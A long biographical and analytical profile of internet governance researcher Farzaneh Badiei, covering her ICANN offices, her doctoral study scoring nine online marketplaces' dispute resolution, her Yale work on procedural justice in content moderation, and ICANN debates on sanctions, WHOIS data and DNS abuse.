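# Farzaneh Badiei: From Civil Society at ICANN to Digital Medusa

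## Who is Farzaneh Badiei, and what institutions has she worked in?

Farzaneh Badiei is a researcher and advocate in internet governance, the field concerned with who makes the rules for the internet's shared systems and the platforms that run on it. She is known mainly for her work at the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the California nonprofit that coordinates the domain name system, where she has led and represented the noncommercial members. She holds a doctorate in law from the University of Hamburg and founded Digital Medusa, which advises on digital governance.

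Her surname appears as both Badiei and Badii, so anyone searching for her work has to try both. She gives it as "Farzaneh Badii (Badiei)" in *Farzaneh Badiei SOI*, the statement of interest she filed with ICANN. ICANN's own pages differ: *Elections-2024* (2024) uses Badii, while *GNSO Council*, the current list of the council she sits on, uses Badiei. *Farzaneh Badii*, a speaker page from the Washington think tank ITIF, uses one spelling in the heading and the other in the text.

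### What ICANN decides, and who votes

A domain name is the part of a web address that people type and remember, with an ending such as .com or .org. ICANN decides which generic endings exist, what the companies that sell names owe their customers and must record about them, and how a trademark owner can challenge someone else's name. It has no say over what a website publishes.

These rules reach people through contracts. Badiei (2015), in *Using Online Arbitration in E-Commerce Disputes*, used the example of the UDRP, a trademark dispute procedure that ICANN requires every registrar (a company that sells domain names) to include in its customer contracts. Because ICANN regulates registrars wherever they are, a buyer (the registrant) who rejects the clause can't get a domain name. Badiei was asking whether people with no alternative truly consent to arbitration, so she chose an extreme example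 of ICANN's power. But other ICANN policies also take effect through the registrar's contract.

Under a treaty, by contrast, governments negotiate a text, ratify it and bind people through their own national laws. Companies and campaigners can lobby the delegations, but only states sign. ICANN practises multistakeholder governance, in which companies, governments, technical experts and civil society make the rules together, and no parliament has to pass the result. Governments advise ICANN through their own committee, but some have wanted more than an advisory role. The Tunis Agenda, which came out of a UN summit in 2005, called for "enhanced cooperation" so that governments could carry out their roles "on an equal footing". Seven years later, there was still no shared understanding of "enhanced cooperation". According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, 60 governments and 80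 other participants met in Geneva in May 2012 to look for one.

ICANN's Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO) is responsible for policy on the generic endings, and the GNSO Council manages that work. The Council has 21 members in two houses, which ICANN compares to those of the US Congress. One house represents the companies under contract with ICANN, which are the registrars and the registries that run whole endings such as .com. The other represents everyone else, with six seats for commercial interests (business users, intellectual property owners and internet providers) and six for the Noncommercial Stakeholder Group (NCSG). A nominating committee appoints one voting member to each house and one non-voting adviser to the Council. ICANN says it chose this arrangement so that no single interest would dominate. The NCSG has six of the thirteen votes in its house, so it needs support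 from the commercial side or the appointee to win a majority there.

ICANN's Non-Commercial Stakeholder Group (NCSG) represents a broad membership that includes charities, schools, consumer and human rights advocates, religious bodies, scientific researchers, and families or individuals who register a name for personal use. It has two constituencies, the Noncommercial Users Constituency (NCUC) and a separate one for not-for-profit organisations. Active NCSG members elect its six councillors. Under the rules for the 2024 vote, at most two councillors could live in the same region, and each gender had to have at least two seats.

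A working group drafts a rule on transfers, for example, which sets how quickly, and after what checks, a registrar must let a customer move a domain name to a competitor. Badiei's statement of interest gives "Transfer Policy" as her entry under working groups. The draft then goes out for public comment, where anyone can object on the record. ICANN's *Public Comment* pages show a comment of this kind that Badiei submitted for the NCSG on 12 February 2026. The working group's chair also reports to the Council during the process. ICANN (2026) scheduled updates from several chairs for 1 October 2026, including the chair of a group on DNS abuse, which is the use of domain names for phishing, malware and botnets.

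When the working group finishes, the Council votes on its recommendations and sends those it approves to the ICANN Board. CircleID's *Shape Internet Policy*, a call for applicants to the Council, describes a councillor's job roughly as guiding the working groups and shaping what the Board receives. If the Board adopts the policy, registrars must follow it, and it appears as a clause in the customer's terms of sale. The NCSG also has a little leverage over who sits on the Board. According to ICANN's *GNSO Council resolutions 16 April 2026* (2026), nobody can win the Board's Seat 14 without the votes of both the commercial group and the NCSG.

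### A career in dates

Badiei has held several research jobs alongside her posts at ICANN. The dates below come from ICANN's records where those exist, and otherwise from her published biographies.

| Years | Research and employment | Role at ICANN |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 to 2013 or 2014 | Consultant, secretariat of the UN Internet Governance Forum, Geneva | Began attending meetings as an ICANN fellow (year unknown) |
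| 2015 or shortly before | Visiting scholar, Syracuse University | |
| 2016 | Associate researcher, Humboldt Institute, Berlin | |
| 2017 to 2019 | Executive director, Internet Governance Project, Georgia Tech | Chair of the NCUC, 2017; chair of the NCSG, November 2017 to November 2018 |
| In post in 2021 | Director, Social Media Governance Initiative, Yale Law School | |
| After Yale | Founder, Digital Medusa | GNSO councillor from November 2024; second term runs to the 2028 annual meeting |
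| From April 2026 | Senior research fellow, The Future of Free Speech, Vanderbilt University | Still a councillor |

She earned her master's degree in law from Kingston University in Britain before all of this or early in it. The author's note to her 2015 article mentions the degree but doesn't give a year.

Badiei first learned of ICANN while researching online dispute resolution, the use of the internet to settle disputes, according to *User:Farzaneh*, an ICANNWiki profile from her time as a doctoral student. She got to know the organisation better at the Internet Governance Forum's secretariat, then began attending ICANN meetings through its fellowship programme.

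Unlike ICANN, the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) makes no decisions. It came out of the same 2005 summit as the call for enhanced cooperation and first met in 2006. CADE's *Internet Governance Forum* describes a platform that the UN convenes for open dialogue among governments, companies and civil society. It issues no binding rules, and any influence it has comes through the informal norms that spread from its discussions. Its secretariat is at the Palais des Nations in Geneva.

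Critics have long complained that all this talk produces little. Markus Kummer, who ran the secretariat from 2006 to 2010, answered them in his introduction to *Global Information Society Watch 2017*, a collection from the Association for Progressive Communications. He pointed to the national and regional forums that people modelled on the global one without any UN plan. He argued that global discussion tends to stay with broad principles, whereas a national forum can change policy. His best example is Kenya, where the government consulted widely on its internet policy and had it ready when an undersea cable reached Mombasa, and prices came down. But Kummer was defending his own institution, and one country's success does not show that the forums in general have had such effects. In the preface to the same volume, Chat Garcia Ramilo, the association's director, warned that one or two interests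 can capture a national forum and that the regular participants can become a closed group.

Badiei arrived at the secretariat in 2011, the year after Kummer's tenure ended. By then national or regional forums had appeared in every part of the world. Their organisers had recently met in Vilnius, where some wanted their meetings to prepare for the global IGF and others preferred to concentrate on local problems. Badiei's biographies give her title, consultant, but not her duties, so it is hard to say how much of this she dealt with. She later wrote the 2017 collection's chapter on how the national forums and the UN forum depend on each other, subtitled "A reciprocal relationship". She also worked at some point as project manager of the IGF Academy, a programme of the organisation iRights.

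Her biographies differ on when she left Geneva. The student profile gives 2011 to 2013, while Tech Policy Press' *Farzaneh Badiei* and the ITIF page both give 2011 to 2014. The student profile was written closer to the events, which counts in its favour, but it is a wiki page, and without a UN record the end date is uncertain.

ICANNWiki's main entry on Badiei dates her visit to Syracuse to 2015, but her article in the first issue of a journal's 2015 volume already refers to it in the past tense. The visit therefore either took place very early that year or began before it. In the same general period, she did research at the University of St. Gallen's law school and worked briefly with the Internet and Jurisdiction Project in Paris, but neither position has a firm date.

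The Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) studies how digital technology changes social life, and its *Research Report 2025* (2025) calls it the first institute in Germany with that focus. Badiei was an associated researcher in its "Internet and Media Regulation" area, according to HIIG's *Farzaneh Badiei*, and ICANNWiki dates the position to 2016. The institute's page lists one publication by her, a 2017 blog post on blockchain technology with two co-authors. She had moved to Georgia Tech by then, so the blog post is little evidence of when she left Berlin. Her role at HIIG was probably modest. The student profile lists her as a fellow there while she was finishing her thesis at Hamburg's Institute of Law and Economics on a scholarship from the German Research Foundation.

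That thesis dealt with how online marketplaces settle disputes. The biographies don't establish the year she received her doctorate. Her 2015 article describes her as a doctoral candidate, while ICANNWiki cites a form from October 2015 for its statement that she holds the degree. That date is hard to reconcile with her thesis being unfinished during a 2016 post in Berlin.

Badiei's career is better documented from 2017, because ICANN kept its own records. ICANN lists her as chair of the NCSG from November 2017 to November 2018. The biography at Georgia Tech's Internet Governance Project places her year as chair of the NCUC just before that, in 2017. It also describes her as the project's former executive director and a research associate in the university's School of Public Policy, so she seems to have kept a tie to Georgia Tech for a while after giving up the directorship. She then moved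 to Yale. The programme of a 2021 conference, IGF-USA's *Farzaneh Badiei*, lists her as running the Social Media Governance Initiative there, but the biographies don't give the month she started.

A University of Milan fellowship page, ISLC's *Farzaneh Badiei*, covers fellowships in 2022/2023 and 2023/2025 but gives an outdated description of her as chair of the NCUC. The dated sources place her in that post in 2017, and *2026 NCUC Election Results* (Glandon, 2026) reports that the constituency elected Wisdom Donkor in June 2026. Only ITIF's page lists her as head of outreach and engagement at the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, an association of technology companies. It gives no dates for the job, but the events it lists are from April and September 2022, between her term as NCSG chair and her election to the Council.

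That election took place in early summer 2024, with five candidates for three two-year seats. ICANN (2024) recorded her as an incoming councillor at the 13 November meeting. An earlier version of ICANN's *GNSO Council* page listed her first term as ending at the 2026 annual meeting, and the current version lists a second term ending at the 2028 annual meeting.

Her newest research post moves her work towards free expression. The Future of Free Speech (2026), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, announced on 13 April that she would lead a project on digital sovereignty, the claim by states to control the internet within their borders. The project is to examine how governments use that claim to justify regulating content, keeping data inside the country and controlling infrastructure. According to the announcement, she has "nearly two decades" of experience across law, technology and human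 rights. The figure in the 2021 conference biography was "nearly a decade" in internet governance, which is consistent with a start in Geneva in 2011 and would mean about fifteen years by 2026. The longer figure presumably includes her legal training.

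## How did she study the fairness of private dispute resolution and content moderation?

In her academic research, Badiei studied private companies that settle other people's disputes and what would make their procedures fair. Her 2015 article on online arbitration started from a problem of consent. An arbitrator has authority because both sides agree to let a private person decide. That agreement means little for domain name buyers bound by ICANN's UDRP, and Badiei saw the same problem with consumers who must accept a company's standard terms.

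Following the arbitration scholars Gabrielle Kaufmann-Kohler and Thomas Schultz, she argued that a fair and inexpensive procedure may make up for the missing consent, and she did not conclude that these clauses are void. Although this argument depends on the procedure being fair, she also wanted to simplify it, because full due process can make a small claim too slow and costly to bring. She accepted that the safeguards could vary with the type of dispute, but she still required independent and impartial arbitrators unless both parties agreed otherwise.

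The UDRP is a hard case for this argument. In her later thesis, Badiei cited evidence that the firms that decide these cases favor trademark owners, who bring the complaints and usually pay the fees. If so, the procedure lacks the fairness that was supposed to replace consent. She pointed to a remedy from the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller, who wanted a third party, rather than the complainant, to choose the firm.

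### The thesis on online marketplaces

In her doctoral thesis, *The Institutional Design of B2B Online Market Intermediaries’ Dispute Resolution*, Badiei (2017) asked whether business-to-business marketplaces uphold procedural justice when a buyer and a supplier have a dispute. Procedural justice is the fairness of the process used to reach a decision, not of the outcome. The thesis covers commercial sites such as Alibaba. It doesn't cover ICANN or similar bodies, and she put ICANN in a different class of private justice, in which a government delegates the power to make and enforce rules. She defended the thesis in Hamburg on 20 September 2016, so the wiki profile that says she held the doctorate in 2015 is wrong.

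A buyer who receives faulty goods from abroad can sue, but a court's authority stops at the border. Arbitration only partly solves this, because the winner may still need a court to collect the money. A marketplace that is holding the buyer's payment can refund it without a court.

Badiei used transaction cost economics to explain why a marketplace would offer dispute resolution. Transaction costs are what traders spend on finding each other, bargaining and enforcing the deal, on top of the price of the goods. A site that lowers these costs attracts traders, and a working dispute service is one way to lower them. But a company has a commercial reason to offer the service only if it adds more value than it costs to run.

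Her standard of fairness came partly from legal philosophy and partly from surveys of businesses. Some philosophers call a procedure just if it produces accurate results, and others call it just if the parties can participate fully. Badiei preferred a third approach, which weighs both aims against their cost. She relied on evidence such as a World Intellectual Property Organization survey of 393 respondents in 62 countries, 71% of whom considered cost when negotiating a dispute clause. For international contracts, 56% considered time, 52% enforceability and 44% neutrality.

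The psychologist Allan Lind had argued that cost and delay don't affect how fair a procedure seems to litigants in general. Badiei replied that commercial parties are different. The survey only partly supports her, because a firm can dislike an expensive procedure without thinking it unjust.

She settled on four criteria:

- Accessibility: the parties can take part, and doing so costs less than the claim is worth. A rational claimant files only if p × w > c, where p is the chance of winning, w the amount at stake and c the cost of the case.
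- Neutrality: the decision depends only on the evidence and arguments.
- Effectiveness: the system can make both sides take part and comply. This depends on the size of the sanction multiplied by the probability that it will follow.
- Efficiency: the process takes as little time and money as possible.

The decisions themselves would have been the best test of fairness, but marketplaces usually keep them confidential, so Badiei studied how each system was designed. She used a method from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who analysed institutions by dividing them into seven elements, such as who takes part, what they may do, what they know and what they stand to gain or lose. The legal scholar Lisa Bingham had already applied this method to dispute systems. Badiei reduced it to five points: who controls the process, whether it is in-house, what type of procedure it is (arbitration or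 something less binding), how the decision-makers earn their money, and whether anyone outside oversees them.

### Scoring nine marketplaces

Badiei picked nine sites that either settled disputes themselves or sent them to someone else. Alibaba, DHgate and Made-in-China were general wholesale sites for Chinese goods. HQEW, also Chinese, specialised in electronics, and GlobalMarket connected certified Chinese suppliers with foreign buyers. Toadlane (wholesale electronics), RetraceMobile (mobile phones) and Amazon's business platform were American. Teleroute was a freight exchange headquartered in Brussels.

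She read each site's terms and policies and checked them against 23 yes/no items, giving one point for each fairer answer. The table adds up the points from her score sheets. The accessibility totals differ because one item, on appealing a rejected claim, did not apply to five sites.

| Marketplace | Web traffic rank, April 2016 | Accessibility | Neutrality | Effectiveness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
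| Amazon | 6 | 11 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| Alibaba | 60 | 10 of 11 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| DHgate | 1,260 | 11 of 11 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Made-in-China | 1,738 | 9 of 12 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| GlobalMarket | 29,528 | 10 of 11 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| HQEW | 80,956 | 9 of 12 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| Teleroute | 635,735 | 10 of 12 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
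| Toadlane | 1,282,659 | 10 of 11 | 4 of 6 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| RetraceMobile | 21,631,772 | 10 of 11 | 4 of 6 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 |

The three items under effectiveness were an advance agreement between the parties to use escrow, feedback ratings, and a blacklist. In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the deal is settled. Ratings and the blacklist counted only if the site was big enough for a bad rating or a blacklisting to hurt.

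Alibaba received the maximum score of 1. Under its terms, the buyer and supplier first had 30 days to negotiate. If they could not agree, they had seven days to submit evidence, and Alibaba normally decided within 45 days. A party that disliked the decision had 20 days to apply for arbitration in Hong Kong. Otherwise the decision became final, and Alibaba could tell its payment service, Alipay, where to send the money. It could also display a complaint on an uncooperative supplier's page for 90 days and, in severe cases, ban the supplier.

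Made-in-China had a form of feedback and a blacklist but left escrow optional, so it scored 0.67. Toadlane sent its users to an escrow company but had no feedback or blacklist, so it scored 0.33. GlobalMarket scored 0.

The neutrality items were about incentives. Amazon sold its own products, so it could end up judging a competitor. It charged sellers a monthly fee while buyers joined free, and it took a commission on each sale, which could tempt it to favour its busiest sellers. It also decided the disputes itself, and no arbitration law regulated the process. Amazon earned its single point by not charging the parties for the service.

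HQEW had most of the same problems. It owned a maker of circuit boards, earned its membership fees mainly from suppliers and handled complaints itself. Its process did not count as arbitration in China, where the parties must name an official arbitration commission. Badiei singled out Amazon and HQEW as two of the least neutral, although Alibaba and Made-in-China scored no better than HQEW on her own score sheet.

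These scores show a motive for bias, not actual bias. Badiei noted that Alibaba also had a reason not to favor its suppliers, who would stop paying for membership if the buyers left. The item on outside oversight covered only whether the law regulated the site's own process, so Alibaba got no point for it even though a dissatisfied party could go to arbitrators in Hong Kong.

### Did the method favour the biggest sites?

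Badiei counted a site as dominant if it ranked in the top million by traffic, and only dominant sites could earn the points for feedback and blacklists. This makes sense because a supplier might lose more from an Alibaba ban than from paying up, but would lose very little if an obscure site banned it. RetraceMobile could block users who caused others financial losses, but Badiei reasonably thought that few would fear being blocked.

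The scoring itself therefore helps produce the finding that dominant sites are effective. Each of the nine sites also got the same score for feedback as for blacklisting, so popularity in effect counted twice. Popularity alone wasn't enough, though. GlobalMarket easily met the threshold but got neither point because it had neither sanction.

If all four criteria have equal weight, the scores average about 0.88 for DHgate, 0.69 for Alibaba, 0.65 for Amazon and 0.60 for tiny Toadlane. Without effectiveness, Toadlane rises to 0.69, while Alibaba falls to 0.58 and Amazon to 0.53. Alibaba and Amazon, the two biggest sites, therefore score above Toadlane only when effectiveness, the criterion that rewards size, is included. DHgate stays first either way, since it was also free, quick and easy to use. Made-in-China had the lowest average despite having the fourth-best traffic rank.

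Web traffic is a rough measure of dominance. Amazon's rank reflects all its visitors, including ordinary shoppers, so it indicates little about how much a wholesaler depends on Amazon's business platform.

All nine sites passed seven of the twelve accessibility items, such as accepting evidence online and not requiring a lawyer, so those items didn't distinguish between them. For several other items, the pass mark was the median of the same nine sites. A site could pass for speed by being no slower than the median, even if all nine were slow.

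A few scores also conflict with Badiei's own descriptions. She wrote that Teleroute gave no time limit and should get 0 for duration, but its score in the table is 1. She described an escrow service at GlobalMarket that enforced outcomes, but gave it no point for escrow, without explaining why. She listed HQEW among the sites that take a commission, but scored it as not taking one. Some criteria have only two or three items, so one such slip can change a score by a third or a half.

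The largest limitation is that she scored what the companies published, and a company with fair terms can still decide disputes carelessly. HQEW published some of its complaint decisions, and Badiei welcomed this as a step towards transparency but left the decisions out of the scoring. She stated that the nine cases she chose couldn't represent all marketplaces. The thesis is more useful as a checklist for finding weak points in the design of a dispute resolution system than as a ranking of how fairly companies treated traders.

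Her proposals for redesign are practical and don't depend much on the ranking. She wanted marketplaces to give up the power to reject claims at their discretion, and to shorten the wait before a trader can file one. She favoured sending disputes to an outside body for neutrality, especially where the marketplace sells its own goods. Compulsory escrow, agreed before a dispute arises, would make the outcome easier to enforce.

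Outside referral costs money, however. Toadlane and RetraceMobile sent unresolved disputes through their escrow company to an independent arbitration service. The escrow company covered one case a year, and each case after that cost $175. This arrangement raised both sites' scores for neutrality but lowered their scores for cost. For a trader with a small claim, a free in-house decision may be worth the risk of some bias.

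### From marketplaces to social media

At Yale Law School, Badiei went from studying disputes over goods to studying disputes over social media posts. In 2021 she was directing the Social Media Governance Initiative (SMGI), which was part of the Justice Collaboratory, a research centre whose founding directors are the psychologist Tom Tyler and the law professor Tracey Meares.

Procedural justice meant something different at Yale than in Badiei's Hamburg thesis. Tyler and Meares had spent two decades studying why people obey the law, and argued that the threat of punishment works less well than its supporters think. People follow rules more willingly if they believe the authority behind them is legitimate, and they judge legitimacy largely by how the authority treats them. They want a chance to give their side, neutral decisions, respect, and signs that the authority means well. Of these,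 only neutrality was among the four criteria in Badiei's thesis, which looked for features that would serve a trader with a claim. The Yale approach depends on whether people feel fairly treated, including those who lose.

In 2021 Badiei co-wrote the introduction to a special issue of the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, a collection of papers from a small conference. In *In a New Light*, Venkatesh, Tyler and colleagues argued that platforms had copied the deterrence model of criminal law by removing a post, then suspending the account, then banning the user. They also thought that outsiders were lobbying the wrong people, because critics usually deal with a company's policy staff, while the engineers and product managers who design the platform have more influence over how users behave. They compared this with road safety, where airbags and crumple zones save more lives than speed limits.

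In a paper in the issue that bears directly on Badiei's thesis, Paolo Parigi and Dan Lainer-Vos argued that online reputation systems have undermined trust, because ratings replace the trust people once built by dealing with each other. Badiei had treated ratings as a means of enforcement. Both views can be right, because a rating may make a supplier pay what he owes without making anyone trust him more generally.

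Her own research contribution was an article with Meares and Tyler on "community vitality". The three wanted platforms to help users adopt the rules as their own, so that communities would largely police themselves. They saw removing harmful posts as at best a beginning, because a group without abuse can still be useless to its members. Their examples of vital communities included neighbours who used Nextdoor, a local social network, to help elderly people during the pandemic.

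The authors used Facebook to show how little say users had. The company had rules from at least 2006 but didn't publish its moderators' guidelines until 2018. In 2009 it let users vote on policy changes, but few did, and in 2012 it proposed to end the votes. The authors blamed the design, since users could vote only on changes Facebook had already drawn up. The low turnout may also mean that most people don't want to help govern a website, which would be a problem for any plan that relies on communities to make and enforce their own norms.

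The authors also saw a commercial obstacle. Platforms like results they can count, and removed posts are easy to count, much as arrests are for the police. The authors therefore suggested benchmarks and an experiment that a company could use to test their approach, which in 2021 was still mainly a theory carried over from policing and courts.

The initiative also worked with companies directly. Badiei and her co-authors wrote that, in their experience, many platforms relied on "get-tough" methods. SMGI's *The Procedural Justice Framework for Tech Professionals* is a more detailed, practical guide based on five years of partnerships with platforms. Vivian Zhao, Jackson Akselrad and Matt Katsaros, who was by then the director, wrote it without Badiei. They advise companies to tell users exactly which rule a post broke and why the rule exists, and to let users explain themselves in an appeal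 instead of only pressing a button.

The guide summarises three studies that tested these ideas online. In the first, researchers surveyed Twitter users who had broken a rule in the previous 30 days, and compared their answers with their conduct over the six months before and three months after. A tenth of them hadn't known that Twitter had rules. Users who felt more fairly treated broke fewer rules later, and whether they agreed with the removal of their tweet made no significant difference. This fits the theory well, but people who are inclined to follow rules may also be quicker to call the process fair.

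A survey of Facebook users gave a similar result, even after the researchers controlled for earlier violations. They then ran a randomised experiment, which provides stronger evidence. Some users received a short lesson about the rules in the week after Facebook removed their post, and they then followed the rules slightly more often and filed fewer appeals. The experiment supports explaining the rules, but it didn't test respect or the chance to be heard. The fall in appeals is also hard to interpret, because users who accept a mistaken removal don't help the platform find its mistakes.

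The third study covered 32 million Reddit posts. Users who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have another post removed, and the researchers estimated that explaining every removal could cut the likelihood of further removals by 20%. But moderators chose who received an explanation, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Explanations from a bot worked as well as those from a person, which is useful for large platforms but in tension with SMGI's warning that users often find automated treatment disrespectful.

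## What has she argued at ICANN and with Milton Mueller?

Badiei was already active at ICANN when she became executive director of the Internet Governance Project (IGP) in 2017. IGP is a research group at Georgia Tech that studies who controls the internet and argues for its own views at ICANN. Its director, Milton Mueller, is a professor of public policy who has published on ICANN since 1999. He taught at Syracuse University's School of Information Studies until 2015, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. Badiei's IGP biography places her research visit at the same school, so they may have met there.

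Mueller lists three articles and a book chapter he wrote with Badiei. The 2020 chapter is a history of internet governance as an idea and a field of study. The articles are more closely related to her work at ICANN.

*Governing Internet Territory* (January 2017) is about the two-letter domain endings that stand for countries, such as .ir for Iran. Governments often treat these endings as part of their national territory. In the United States, people with court judgments against Iran tried to seize .ir as Iranian property, and an appeals court turned them down in 2016. Mueller and Badiei were sceptical of the governments' claim to sovereignty and took seriously the idea that the right to run an ending is a kind of property. In July 2017, Mueller told an ICANN working group that IGP had put country endings on its list of topics.

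In *Requiem for a Dream* (March 2019), Badiei and Mueller argued that engineers can't secure human rights by building them into the internet's technical design. Encryption can make a message harder to read, for example, but it can't stop a government from jailing the sender. Badiei's later requests at ICANN fit this view, since she mostly asks for contract terms, audits and ways to complain.

*Cyber Attribution* (April 2019), written with Karl Grindal and Brenden Kuerbis, asked whether a new institution could identify who was behind a cyberattack and be believed across borders. A government that blames a rival has a political interest in the answer and often keeps its evidence secret. IGP favoured a body independent of governments, which would be more neutral but might lack the intelligence governments hold.

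### Her offices at ICANN

In an introduction she wrote for a policy group in 2018, Badiei said she started at ICANN through a fellowship in 2013. She then joined the working group on ICANN's accountability and served as the European member of the NCUC's executive committee.

She ran for NCUC chair in November 2016. In her candidate statement, she promised transparency, more say for members in decisions, better gender balance and more members from under-represented regions. She also wanted to get a proposed policy committee working. She called the executive committee's tasks mainly administrative, but thought its members had to understand policy to recruit people and earn the respect of the most active volunteers. The statement is about running the constituency and contains almost nothing on what ICANN's policies should be.

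She won, and a year later became chair of the whole NCSG. By June 2026 she was chairing the NCSG's policy committee and sitting on the GNSO Council. She therefore often speaks for the group, and her own opinions can differ from its agreed position.

### US sanctions and domain names

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, enforces sanctions that all US citizens and companies must follow. ICANN is a California corporation, so it can't accredit registrars from the targeted countries or sign contracts with anyone on OFAC's lists, as Pérez Fernández (2023) explained in *Restraining ICANN*. The US government gave up its direct supervision of ICANN in 2016, but ICANN remained under US law.

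The accountability working group's subgroup on jurisdiction took up the problem in 2017. ICANN listed Badiei and Mueller among the 14 members at the subgroup's meeting on 26 July. Mueller wanted the group to stop discussing its agenda and get to the issues. Badiei asked whether members should send ICANN's lawyers written questions or invite them to a meeting. Her question was procedural, so the meeting shows that she took part but not what she thought about sanctions.

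By September the subgroup had draft recommendations, which its members debated by email in *OFAC Recommendation* (Ojedeji, 2017). They wanted ICANN to apply for a general licence, a standing permission from OFAC that would replace case-by-case approval. They also wanted ICANN to tell registrars outside the United States that a contract with ICANN did not by itself oblige them to follow US sanctions, a clarification Mueller called important. Some of these registrars seemed to be copying the terms of American companies.

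Kavouss Arasteh, a member who said the sanctions severely affected his side, wanted to go further by adding that two registrars, GoDaddy and OnlineNIC, had put pressure on Iranian customers. Greg Shatan, who led the subgroup, replied that both were American and might simply be obeying the law. Paul Rosenzweig, another member, objected to a plan for a survey to "prove" that foreign registrars were applying US sanctions, because no one yet knew whether they were. He also thought the treatment of customers was a new issue, separate from a licence for ICANN's own contracts.

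Samantha Eisner, ICANN's deputy general counsel, gave the subgroup most of the clarification it wanted. She agreed that OFAC's rules did not apply to a registrar solely because of its contract with ICANN, but added that ICANN could not advise registrars on which laws did apply to them. A cautious registrar could still decide that Iranian customers weren't worth the risk, and GoDaddy would still have its own obligations even if ICANN got a licence.

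The underlying problem remained six years later. Pérez Fernández examined four possible solutions: moving ICANN abroad, placing it under UN oversight, letting the internet community develop its own sanctions, and giving ICANN partial immunity under a 1945 US law. He found legal, technical or political difficulties with each and concluded that no foolproof solution existed.

### Who may see a registrant's data?

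For years, anyone could use WHOIS, a public lookup service, to find the name and contact details of a domain's owner. This helped police and trademark lawyers, but it also exposed dissidents and ordinary people who ran websites from home. Mueller published on WHOIS and privacy as early as 2008. The dispute over public access became urgent in 2018, when the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect and most registrars hid the personal details.

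Badiei chaired the NCSG at the time. The NCSG had been writing to ICANN about WHOIS since December 2017, and she represented the group in the policy process that had to produce new rules. She was also researching and blogging about WHOIS at IGP.

The new rules had to settle who could still obtain the hidden data. Trademark owners wanted it for disputes over domain names, and law enforcement wanted it for investigations. ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) has pressed for easier access, and its *WHOIS and Registration Data Issues* explains why. Some requests involve the exploitation of children or an imminent threat to life or critical infrastructure, and a slow response to these can cause harm.

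In September 2020 the GNSO Council adopted 18 recommendations for a central system to handle requests. ICANN then found that the system would cost millions of dollars, and in November 2023 it launched a cheaper pilot, the Registration Data Request Service. It passes requests to registrars, who decide whether to release the data. Registrars could choose whether to take part.

Neither side had much reason to be pleased with the early results. A year after the launch, users had looked up 18,248 domains but made only 2,025 requests, of which registrars had fully or partly approved 445 (22%). About a third of the lookups were for domain endings the service didn't cover, and another third were for domains at registrars that hadn't joined. The GAC therefore wants to make participation mandatory. It also wants registrars to reveal the customers who use their own proxy services, which replace a customer's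 details with the service's.

ICANN's Board decided in October 2025 to continue and promote the pilot. Badiei criticised the resolution on behalf of the NCSG at ICANN's *Joint Session* (2026) in March. She pointed out that its account of community concerns covered only those of people seeking data and left out the risk to registrants. She asked the Board to encourage "responsible" use and make clear that a request creates no right to the data. Greg DiBiase, a Board member, replied that they largely agreed and that registrars could refuse requests. His colleague Wes Hardaker argued that checking the identity of police officers would protect registrants, because registrars would know who was asking.

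Badiei accepted that, but she wanted the check to cover more than identity. At ICANN's *NCSG Policy Committee Work Session (1 of 2)* (2026) on 8 June, she said her side had asked for proof that an agency's own country allowed it to obtain private data. Most of the group working on the system wanted only to confirm that the agency was real. One argument against her was that a global system shouldn't create barriers for some countries' police. She didn't expect to win, although Steve Crocker, another participant, had supported her.

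As a fallback, she wanted registrars to weigh the rights of everyone affected before releasing data, and to consider, for example, whether the request came from a repressive government during a wave of protests. Andrew Campling, a consultant at the session, asked if this would include the rights of victims, and she said it would. Another participant, Benjamin Akinmoyeje, said a busy registrar may know nothing about the country's politics. Badiei liked his idea of giving registrars a reference source, and suggested the country rankings by Freedom House, an American advocacy group.

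She also asked ICANN's compliance staff what happens when a registrar mishandles a customer's data. They said they could check whether the contract contained the required privacy clauses but couldn't enforce them for an individual customer. Campling suggested that people in countries with weak privacy laws could choose a European registrar. Badiei replied that many people buy through a reseller and few would pursue a complaint with a foreign regulator. She would like ICANN to hold every registrar to one global privacy standard, which she called a "dream".

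The fight over WHOIS has gone better for registrants than Badiei's account of recent votes suggests, mainly because of European law. The public can no longer see most of the data, and registrars can still refuse requests for it. But the NCSG failed to keep the present form of urgent requests out of the policy. Badiei told the session that they had lost many battles but had also won a lot.

### Checking a customer's other domains

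Since 5 April 2024, ICANN's contract has required registrars to act when they have good evidence that a domain is being used for DNS abuse. The duty covers only that domain, not the customer's others. GNSO's *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026) describes how a criminal can exploit this by registering many domains for one phishing campaign, losing them one at a time as people report them, and carrying on with the rest. The proposed remedy is an "associated domain check", in which the registrar looks for abuse on linked domains, such as others in the same account.

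The proposal has broad support. At ICANN's *GAC Discussion on DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2026), a speaker called such abuse "still rampant" and recalled that governments wanted new rules before ICANN adds more domain endings. The Business Constituency (2026), which represents companies that use domain names, wanted minimum obligations that ICANN could enforce, but warned against publishing exact detection thresholds that criminals could use as a guide. The ISPCP, which represents internet providers, supported the proposal but asked for solid evidence before a check and different treatment for hacked domains, whose owners are victims themselves.

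NCSG (2025) warned in August that registrars could suspend innocent people's domains because of a loose association with an abusive one. When the Council voted in December to start work on the rules, Bruna dos Santos abstained. Badiei and Dos Santos (2025) explained the abstention on the group's behalf in *Statement for the Record on DNS Abuse Mitigation PDPs Motion*. They complained that ICANN's preparatory report had dismissed their requests for remedies because of a lack of data, while relying on outside studies that hadn't interviewed affected registrants.

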